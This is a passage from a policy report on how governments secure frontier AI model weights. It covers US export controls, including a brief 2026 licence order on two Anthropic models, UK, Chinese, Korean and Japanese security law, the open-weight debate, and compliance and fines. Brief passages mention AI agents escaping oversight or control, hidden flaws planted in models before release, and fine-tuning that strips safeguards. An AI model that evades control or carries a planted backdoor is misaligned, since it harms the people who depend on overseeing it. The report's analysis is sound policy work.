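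Location checks would make resale much harder to hide, as long as nobody can copy the key out of the chip. They would not prevent remote access, since a customer in Shanghai could use a chip that correctly reports being in Malaysia. They also would not protect weights from theft, although they might alert the owner if someone removed a whole server.

In late November 2026, members of both parties tried to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers circulated language drawn from the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other bills. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. If passed, it would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority over rented computing power.

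House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. On 1 December, however, the provisions were still proposals, and it was unclear which would be included. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, but this is a company policy that it could change without congressional approval.

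### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imposing a licence requirement on the company's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Congress saw this as the Commerce Department's first use of export controls directly on AI models. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on the letter, Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

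The order covered every foreign national, including those inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic disabled all access to both models that evening. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which users were US citizens, and the order would have applied to its foreign employees too.

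The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time. A congressional letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), said the licence requirement appeared to be "a significant new application" of powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

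On 26 June, Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to organisations listed in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. The exemption did not mention Fable 5. After his department evaluated "diversion risks", Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards", which the letter did not explain.

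Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his statement that exports of the models no longer required a licence. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic confirmed this the same day and said it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

This was a one-off order, not a security standard. It applied to two models from one company and placed no duty on a rival that stored an equally capable model carelessly. The department published no criteria that another developer could have used to avoid the same treatment. The reported concern was who might use the models. The safeguards that satisfied Lutnick may have included better protection of the weights, because theft is one form of diversion, but neither side has said so.

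The shutdown also did nothing by itself to protect the weights, because turning off a service leaves the weight file on the same servers with the same security measures. It did deprive legitimate users of the model, and Axios reported that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The Diffusion Rule had taken nearly the opposite approach, with detailed rules for guarding weights and few restrictions on selling access.

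Semafor nevertheless saw the partial exemption as the start of a new regulatory regime that gave the government control over the release of frontier models. But BIS noted in January 2025 that the Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and an unpublished letter to one company is hard to reconcile with transparency or predictability.

### Export controls under the six questions

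| Question | Diffusion Rule's data-centre conditions | Gulf approvals | Remote-access rule | Order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule in force? | No. BIS never enforced it and repealed most of it in November 2026 | Approved in November 2025. The terms are not public | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | No. It lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Whom and what does it cover? | Approved operators, for chips, weights and training techniques | G42 and Humain, for chips. Coverage of weights is unknown | Suppliers and data centres worldwide, for advanced chips | Anthropic, for two models |
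| Does it require protection, or only disclosure? | Protection and reporting | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Limits on customers and destinations, with no published duty to protect weights | A licence before foreigners could have access |
| Against which attacker? | Mainly China and other embargoed countries | Not public | Companies from China and other embargoed countries, as customers | Foreign military intelligence, as users |
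| Who checks? | Private assessors every year, and BIS audits | BIS, by unknown methods | Suppliers check data centres' customers, and BIS grants licences | The Commerce Department |
| Has a breach had consequences? | Never possible | None announced | None announced. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence | No breach alleged. The order itself led to the shutdown |

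## The United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

The United States can use chip exports to set conditions for data centres abroad, but most governments have to rely on domestic law. None of the main AI and cybersecurity laws in the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan mentions model weights, so these countries protect weights only to the extent that their general rules cover them.

### Data centres in the United Kingdom

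In September 2024, the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. In *Data centres*, a 2026 briefing for members of Parliament, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues put the country's capacity at about 2 gigawatts and cited a government estimate that the UK will need 6 gigawatts by 2030. The designation gives operators better access to government help in an emergency, but it doesn't require them to take any security measures. Data centres have so far been outside cyber regulation, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a law-firm briefing.

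The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 to reform the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, according to the Bill's overview page, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The Bill had reached the House of Lords by June 2026. On 30 November it was not yet law, though the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

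The Bill would cover data centres with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site solely for its own needs. It would also cover foreign operators that provide the service in the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them.

These thresholds reflect how much of the economy might depend on a site, which is a poor guide to the value of the files stored there. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have enough memory to run a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. Together they draw about 20 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the lower threshold. At that rate, a developer could run a private research site with nearly 8,000 such chips and stay below 10 megawatts.

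Operators above the thresholds would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage the risks to their systems, but the Bill doesn't specify what kind of attacker those measures must withstand. In a co-location centre, where customers rent space for their own machines, the duty would probably cover only the operator's building, power supply and computers. The model weights would be on the tenant's servers, and the tenant might have no duty under the Bill.

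The 2018 Regulations, however, already cover cloud companies, so a cloud company that hosts a frontier model for British customers has a general security duty whatever happens to the Bill. Enforcement of that duty seems to have been weak. In a committee hearing reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*, an MP told regulators that some in industry were concerned about low levels of incident reporting and enforcement under the existing rules.

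The Bill would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As introduced, it set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches, and £10 million or 2 percent for lesser ones.

The power to issue national security directions could matter more for weights than the ordinary duty. Ministers could direct a regulated company if an attack on it would threaten national security, whoever the attacker was, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026). They could presumably order a data centre that held a frontier model to defend the model against a foreign intelligence service. The maximum fine for ignoring a direction was £17 million or 10 percent of turnover in the original Bill.

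Ministers could also bring new sectors under the Regulations, according to a summary given to MPs in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. If frontier AI development qualified, the UK could create a security duty for developers without passing another Act. Both powers take effect only if a minister uses them, so neither yet gives companies a standard to plan for.

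Singapore has taken a similar route and finished sooner. Its Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, because they use at least 10 megawatts or earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in the country. The licence rules cover physical security, but they are mainly about keeping services running through fires, floods and power cuts, and copying a model does not interrupt service.

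### An AI clause, but no frontier AI law

The British Bill originally contained little about AI. In August 2026, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether its definition of a "relevant digital service" included large language models, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the proposal on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's briefing.

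The UK government tabled its own clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help find out how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, but further regulations and a consultation will have to supply the details.

Critics disagree about how much power the clause gives. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that officials would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. If a British energy company used an American model, for instance, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the Bill. Miller complained in *Cyber security* that the clause does too little. By his account, it lets the government gather information after an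 incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but reporting near misses remains voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Both are opinion pieces, and they may describe different aspects of the same clause, since gathering information can include inspections and tests. Neither mentions a duty to protect weights. The clause as Miller describes it might not apply if a person secretly copied a model, because no agent would have escaped anyone's control.

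The UK has a strong AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no frontier AI law for it to enforce. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and that the government couldn't rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. But the Institute mostly examines what models can do, and it depends on developers' cooperation. It can't enter a server room on its own authority or fine a company for leaving model weights unprotected.

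In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still expected an AI bill that year, probably with some features of the EU's AI Act (*Beyond the Binary*). No such law has followed. In late November 2026, the Institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham responded by creating a Cabinet committee and seeking an international agreement.

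Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would have independent experts check that developers manage risks, and would keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The second aim could cover the theft of model weights. The compact is still a plan for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and British developers would have no new duties until governments agreed on the text and Parliament acted on it.

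### China's graded protection scheme

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 made the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) compulsory. Network operators must rank each of their systems from 1 to 5, based on how badly damage to the system would harm individuals, public order or national security. They must file any ranking of Level 2 or above with the police, who can reject it.

The main technical standard for the scheme, GB/T 22239 of 2019, describes the outside attacker that each level should withstand:

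| MLPS level | Outside attacker |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | An individual with very few resources |
| Level 2 | A small organisation with few resources |
| Level 3 | An organised group with considerable resources |
| Level 4 | A state-level or hostile organisation with ample resources |

The standard omits Level 5, which is for systems whose failure would do exceptionally serious harm to national security. The other four levels closely resemble RAND's scale and identify the attacker more clearly than Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does. But because a system's level depends on the harm its failure would cause, a company's weight storage reaches Level 4 only if the operator and the authorities accept that its loss would seriously damage national security or do exceptional harm to public order.

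Large public cloud platforms in China commonly rank at Level 3. A developer that kept its weights on such a platform would have, on paper, defences against organised criminals but not against a foreign state. An MLPS certificate covers only the system the assessor examined, so a Level 3 certificate for a company's chatbot does not show how the company protects the separate network where it trains its next model.

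Under the scheme's 2007 rules, licensed assessors must examine Level 3 systems at least once a year and Level 4 systems at least every six months, and the police inspect them equally often. In 2018, the Ministry of Public Security issued further rules that allowed police to enter the premises and machine rooms of internet companies, including data centres. The authorities don't normally publish the results of inspections, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they are.

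China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The maximum fine for neglecting security duties is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but it applies only when the results are exceptionally serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. A large data leak can bring a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan. Model weights are data in a computer, but the provision seems aimed at customer records, so it is unclear whether stolen weights would count as leaked data.

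The police regularly publicise cases in which they warned or fined an organisation under the scheme after a hack. The fines are often only tens of thousands of yuan, and most of the cases concern leaked personal information or hijacked websites. These cases show that a breach can lead to punishment, but not that any organisation has been punished for losing a frontier model.

The amended law also has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing facilities, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no specific duty to guard their models. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures also exempt research that a company doesn't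 offer to the public in China.

Since February 2026, China has had a separate standard for computing centres, GB/T 45958, which sets out a security framework for AI computing platforms. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies need not follow it unless a regulator or a contract requires it. The binding duty is still the general one under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS).

### South Korea and Japan

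South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 calculations. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act goes further than a disclosure law because it requires operators to act on risks, but it concerns safety in general and doesn't mention theft, model weights or server rooms.

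A regulator could argue that theft is one of the risks an operator must reduce over a dangerous model's lifecycle, but a developer could reply that the article covers only what the system does to its users and the public. Few if any Korean models are likely to reach the threshold, so an early ruling is improbable.

The Ministry of Science and ICT can demand documents, send officials to a company's premises and order it to correct or stop a violation. A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined only if it then disobeys an order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Before the Act took effect, the ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, so the earliest date for a fine is January 2027.

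Korean law penalizes failures to protect personal data far more heavily than violations of the AI Basic Act. In August 2025, the privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won, roughly 4,500 times the Act's maximum fine, after hackers took the SIM-card data of some 23 million subscribers. Data-protection law would give a developer a strong legal reason to secure a network holding model weights only if the network also held customer records.

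South Korea's Network Act, a general law on information networks, separately requires data-centre businesses to take protective measures for their facilities and obtain a certificate for their security management, which inspectors review each year. These requirements secure the building more reliably than the files on a tenant's servers, as in a British co-location centre.

South Korea also co-hosted the 2024 summit where companies made the Seoul commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories and places the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, though they include security. The AI Basic Act did not turn the commitments into law.

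Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, contains no security duty and no penalties. It calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government study cases of harm and give guidance. The government's AI guidelines for business recommend security measures but are voluntary. A 2025 cyber defence law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents and certain equipment. As passed, it covered sectors such as electricity, telecommunications and finance, but did not treat data centres as a separate sector.

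Japanese developers still have some legal reason to protect their weights because trade-secret law in Japan, as in the other three countries, covers only secrets that their owners properly protect. A company that left a model on an open server might be unable to sue the person who took it. But these laws punish the thief and don't give officials the right to inspect the owner, so each company decides how much risk of theft to accept.

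| Question | United Kingdom | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule in force? | Rules for cloud companies since 2018. The Bill for data centres has not passed | Yes. Amended law since January 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, since September 2025 |
| Whom and what does it cover? | Cloud services now, larger data centres under the Bill | Network operators and their systems | Operators of AI above 10^26 calculations, and separately data-centre businesses | AI businesses in general |
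| Does it require protection, or only disclosure? | Protection of systems, with no mention of weights | Protection of systems, with no mention of weights | Reduction of AI risks, and protection of data-centre facilities | Neither |
| Against which attacker? | None named | Named by level, up to states at Level 4 | None named | None named |
| Who checks? | The data-protection regulator for cloud services, Ofcom for data centres under the Bill | Licensed assessors and the police | The science ministry, and certification bodies for data centres | Nobody checks security under the Act |
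| Has a breach had consequences? | Little enforcement so far, according to industry | Warnings and mostly small fines, none known for weights | No fines under the AI Act before 2027 | The Act has no penalties |

### When the developer publishes the weights

China's inspections address only part of the problem, because several of its leading developers publish their model weights. DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, and Alibaba does the same with much of its Qwen family. Anyone, including a spy, can download published weights, so a custody rule against unauthorised access does not protect them.

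Published models also limit what security can achieve elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap is a year, even perfect security at a closed developer keeps a capability out of general circulation for only about a year. The law therefore mostly delays the spread of capabilities, though the delay may be long enough to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

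Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments also restricted the publication of model weights, as some people think they should, they could move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. Most countries can't train frontier models, and open weights are one of the few ways for them to run capable AI without depending on a foreign cloud. If governments cut off that supply without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign providers and developers outside Western regulation. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI.

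Gomes supports this mostly with evidence about other restrictions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that staff used forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that people evade controls, but not how much use the controls prevented. The survey is also about employees using public chatbots, which has little to do with who can download a model.

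His technical argument is harder to dismiss, because researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own service for customising models. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't prevent this kind of misuse if the company lets customers retrain the model remotely. But the company can monitor that service, refuse a customer or shut the service down, and it can do none of this with a downloaded copy of the model.

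That point is central to the reply from Özcan and colleagues. Nobody can recall a published model any more than a stolen one, and licence terms do little to control how a published model is used. They cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models despite an explicit ban in the licence. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. The researchers would still allow open release, but in tiers. A developer would publish a powerful model only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and would otherwise limit access.

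The same researchers acknowledge that tiers have a weakness, because one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes an equivalent one. A British or EU tiered system would not bind a developer that releases its models from Hangzhou. Gomes would rather put controls in the chips, so that hardware could verify how people run a model, and have an international body loosely comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee them. This would take years, and it would do little about older chips or models small enough to run on a home computer.

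The two sides disagree mainly about publishing weights, which is a separate issue from securing them. A government can let a company publish its weights and still require it to protect them from theft until then. Gomes's displacement argument hardly applies to a security requirement, since securing unreleased weights deprives no one in the Global South of lawful access. Open models do weaken the case for very expensive security, for much the same reason that the EU's Code of Practice exempts models weaker than a downloadable one.

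### What a custody rule still protects

Even a company that eventually publishes all its models has to keep each one secret until release. Its next model may be months from release, and a thief who takes it early gains those months. The company may also find in its final tests that the model is too dangerous to publish, but withholding it won't help if someone has already stolen the weights. Some developers publish their smaller models and keep the largest private.

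The training systems also need protection, above all against sabotage. If an intruder plants a hidden flaw in a model shortly before its open release, the flaw spreads to every download, and the developer can't force anyone to install a corrected file. The developer of a closed model can repair the version on its own servers. Open-weight developers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, so that users can check that their copy is identical to the official one, but this doesn't help if the official copy was already corrupt. For these developers, rules on who may alter a model before release could therefore matter more than rules on who may copy it.

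Besides its published weights, an open-weight developer's facility also holds unpublished research, customers' queries and often other companies' models, and an intruder who controls its chips can run anything on them. China's graded scheme covers these systems whether or not the owner releases its weights, and the British Bill would cover the larger sites. An inspector would have little reason to count copies of a released model, but good reason to check who can change a model still in training.

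## How compliance is checked and breaches punished

A regulator needs legal powers, skilled staff and tests that find real faults in order to check who can copy or alter a model and to punish a company that leaves it exposed. Frontier AI has almost no record of such checks, so the best evidence comes from older industries. The RAND comparison by Mitch and colleagues is the most useful source for its cases and the inspection system it sketches for AI.

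### The evidence from other industries

The researchers combined case studies of US security regimes with existing literature and 17 interviews, conducted between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They count seven cases, but their overview table lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, defence contractors' networks, federal cloud services, health data and payment cards. A later comparison omits federal cloud services, which may explain the difference.

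Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office. A more serious limit is the lack of public data on how secure the regulated organisations are, which prevented the researchers from working out which kind of regime produces the best security. Their cases are good evidence of why organisations fail to comply, but much weaker evidence of how many thefts compliance prevents.

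The paper found that a regime needs an institution with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Its cases include regimes where one of these was weak.

### Authority and staff

Nobody can force AI companies to keep their voluntary commitments, and the electricity industry's early reliability standards had the same weakness. The industry set up the body now called NERC after a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. NERC's standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC itself asked Congress for the power to compel its members, which Congress granted in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

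Legal powers achieve little if a regulator lacks the staff to use them. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US health department, enforces the health-data law HIPAA. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), the office had 130 investigators in 2010, 60 in 2022 and 91 in 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, yearly complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401, or from about 88 to about 510 per investigator, and reports of large data breaches rose from 2 to 721.

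These figures come from the office's reply to its auditors explaining why it needed more money. The complaints include civil-rights cases unrelated to data, and the duty to report breaches was still new in 2010. Even so, the workload clearly grew far faster than the staff. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) reported that the office told the auditors its requests for more funding had been "unavailing".

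Understaffing can also directly weaken security. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, couldn't keep up with applications, so some agencies used services it hadn't certified rather than wait. An AI regulator that took a year to approve each security plan would put developers under similar pressure to proceed without approval.

The rules for chemical plants failed differently, because Congress did not renew them. They covered sites with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals and needed periodic renewal. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them for two years, but a motion to consider the bill in the Senate was blocked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The rules lapsed on 28 July. CISA could then no longer inspect plants or make them follow their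 security plans, as its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* explains.

Until the lapse, CISA checked about 9,000 names a month against a database of suspected terrorists. Over the life of the programme, these checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who wanted access to chemical plants. Four months after the lapse, the agency estimated that at least 200 additional facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues still described the authority as expired. It lapsed despite an almost unanimous House vote to keep it, so an AI security law with an expiry date could also lapse even if hardly anyone opposed it.

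### Tests that miss the faults

Requirements go out of date while the regulator attends to other work. An independent review found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants considered it irrelevant to their systems. A 2019 review found that the electricity standards, which the industry had drafted, still left out some recognised good practices. AI models change much faster than power stations, so a list of required measures for AI facilities would need revision far more often.

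A badly protected organisation can pass a weak test even when the requirements are good. Companies that handle payment cards, for example, have to scan their networks for known flaws. When independent researchers tested the scanning tools, some tools failed to detect such flaws consistently. Assessors had therefore certified organisations with serious, unrepaired weaknesses.

The health-data audits of 2016 and 2017 were narrower still. The Office for Civil Rights had a published list of 180 requirements, but it checked each of 207 organisations against eight of them at most. Only two of the eight concerned security, and both dealt with how an organisation analyses and manages risk, not with physical or technical protection. The office chose these requirements because earlier audits had shown that organisations struggled with them, which was a sensible use of a small budget. It never carried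 out the on-site audits it had planned.

Self-certification is the cheapest test and seems to be the least reliable. The US Defense Department initially let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that hadn't set up multifactor authentication and didn't properly manage known vulnerabilities. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. The payment-card case shows that an outside assessment is also unreliable if the assessor's tools don't work.

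### Repair before punishment

Most of the regimes first give the organisation a plan with deadlines and keep fines for serious, repeated or deliberate failures. This makes sense because officials mainly want the fault repaired, but they have to check that the organisation has repaired it.

In its health-data audits, the Office for Civil Rights found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only one follow-up review on security and two on privacy and breach notification. It did not require the audited organisations to correct their faults, arguing that participation was voluntary and that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General disagreed, because an organisation that has paid a penalty still has to obey the rules.

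The inspector general has the better argument about the duty, but the office could not ask a court to order a repair and had asked Congress for that power. An AI security law could avoid the dispute by stating that payment doesn't end the duty and by letting the regulator obtain a court order.

The nuclear regulator has stronger tools. Operators report security events and performance figures, which help the regulator decide where to send inspectors. It publishes notices of violations and can suspend or revoke an operator's licence. Every company needs a licence to run a reactor, so this threat applies to all operators. A contractor that handles classified information can similarly lose its clearance, but it can avoid the rules by giving up classified work. A frontier developer that needs no licence and has many private customers is in a position closer to the contractor's.

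### Three compliance regimes and a voluntary alternative

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to design three illustrative regimes for AI, and added a fourth model without compulsory standards:

- **A mandatory regime**, which Congress would create by law. An institute in the Department of Commerce would set standards, inspect developers and punish breaches.
- **Authorisation for federal use**, as an extension of FedRAMP. Developers would have to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models.
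- **Industry certification**, run by a consortium of AI companies. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its audits and decisions.
- **Voluntary cooperation**, in which the government would help with technical standards, intelligence, staff vetting and staged attacks, while each company chose its own level of protection.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
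|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory regime | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them on AI companies. The researchers also seem not to have settled every rating, since elsewhere in their report they call the burden of industry certification moderate. The general pattern is still plausible, because a company can leave a voluntary scheme as soon as it becomes expensive.

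The mandatory regime gets a higher security rating ("high") than federal authorisation, largely because developers couldn't opt out of it. Its standards would aim roughly at SL3 and SL4, whereas federal authorisation would require the equivalent of SL5 from a developer whose models process Secret or Top Secret data. Since no company is known to have reached SL5, officials would have to refuse every applicant at that level or relax the requirement.

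The mandatory regime would also cover models far below the frontier. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would face the strictest rules, and those between 10^23 and 10^26 would have yearly audits. The lower limit is a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of models below 10^23 would still have to register them, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. This broad coverage helps explain the heavy burden, which a legislature could reduce considerably by leaving out the lower tiers.

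### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose the mandatory regime is in force and a developer trains its best model at a single site. The procedure below follows the steps Mitch and colleagues propose, with invented details to show what an inspector would look for.

The developer first registers the model and reports how many calculations the training took and whose chips it used. The official who reads the form doesn't need a security clearance but must be able to check the arithmetic. If 40,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second for 100 days, the total is about 1.4 × 10^26. A developer that reported 8 × 10^25 for this run would avoid the strictest tier. An official could catch the error by asking for chip invoices and electricity bills, and should be suspicious of a total submitted without the calculation behind it.

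Next, the developer looks for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff and suppliers, and writes a security plan. The people who run the site have to do most of this work, because a consultant who has never been there can easily write a generic plan. Regulators in other industries provide templates, which help small firms but also make it easy to submit one with only the name changed. A serious plan identifies the servers that hold the model weights, the people who can decrypt the weights, and the weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed.

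The regulator then reviews the plan to decide whether its measures would stop the attackers in question. At least one reviewer should be an engineer who understands large AI systems. Another should know how foreign intelligence services work, and will probably need a clearance, since the best information about their methods is classified. The reviewers will often have no detailed standard to follow. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's 2024 study with five existing catalogues and found no explicit standard for several important measures, including monitoring how people and software interact with the model weights.

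Reviewers can sometimes tell from the records alone that a control exists only on paper. If a manager has to review access to the model weights every month, twelve forms signed on the same afternoon suggest that the monthly reviews didn't happen. But forged or careless paperwork can also look perfect, so someone has to visit the facility.

On site, inspectors examine the building and the access controls, interview staff and compare what they see with the plan. The team needs a specialist in physical security and an engineer who can read access logs. They might ask for the name of someone who left the company last month and check that the person's account no longer works, or look for files as large as the model on a server that the company didn't list. It is also a bad sign if a guard has never heard of a procedure he is supposed to carry out each night. The visit reveals little if the company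 chooses which rooms the inspectors see and which employees they meet.

A penetration test, or staged attack, shows whether the defences work against someone trying to get past them. For the most capable models, the researchers suggest using teams from the NSA or CISA. Some government teams use classified reports to copy the methods of foreign intelligence services, so their members need clearances. These teams can also take longer than most commercial testers, who typically finish in two or three months. CISA once spent eight months assessing a single federal agency.

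The company can make such a test meaningless by excluding the weight store from it or by warning its defenders of the date. The researchers suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers and defenders work together openly. This builds trust and helps the defenders learn, but doesn't show whether they would notice a real intruder. The testers could try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the weights, so that a successful attack doesn't put the model at risk. Finding enough testers may be hard, because government teams have long had staffing problems and CISA's teams lost people in early 2025.

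If inspectors find faults, the developer gets a correction plan. Mitch and colleagues suggest allowing 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, with monthly progress meetings. When a finding rests on classified intelligence, someone at the company needs a clearance, or the government has to write a declassified summary. Clearances normally require US citizenship, and the agency that grants them already has a backlog. If the testers' attack succeeds, they should repeat it after the company responds, because a new policy document may have changed nothing.

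Sanctions are the last step, for a company that doesn't correct its faults. The regulator could fine the company, name it publicly, or stop it from training or releasing frontier models until it has fixed critical problems. The regulator needs lawyers who can present the evidence without revealing how to break into the site. The regulator itself makes enforcement a formality if, for example, the same fault appears in three yearly reports and the company just gets a new deadline each time.

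### A fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue

California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, that would be 0.002 percent of revenue. If the developer saved $20 million a year by leaving out a required protection, it would still be $19 million better off that year after a single fine.

The minimum fine in Senator Warner's bill on model testing, $100,000 a day, adds up to $36.5 million over a year. That is more than the company saved, but only 0.073 percent of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be $1.5 billion, or 75 times the company's annual saving.

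Mitch and colleagues suggest penalties for critical violations that start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day until the company fixes the problem. They would cap the total at a fixed share of revenue, such as 2 percent. A company with $50 billion in revenue would reach its $1 billion cap after 198 days. After that, delay would no longer increase the penalty, and the regulator would have to threaten to stop the company's work.

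A daily fine that starts only after the regulator has found the fault and given notice discourages slow repairs more than it discourages the original breach. A company can ignore the rule for years, fix the problem when caught and pay little. A large single fine can punish the earlier neglect too.

### The chance of getting caught

A company that cares only about money would compare the $20 million it saves by breaking the rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 1 percent a year, even the EU's maximum fine has an expected cost of just $15 million, so the company would break the rule. A smaller fine of $100 million would deter it if the chance were 50 percent, because the expected cost would then be $50 million.

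| Fine for one year's breach | Share of revenue | Yearly chance of payment at which the breach stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.002% | None, because the fine is smaller than the saving |
| $36.5 million | 0.073% | 55% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $1.5 billion | 3% | 1.3% |

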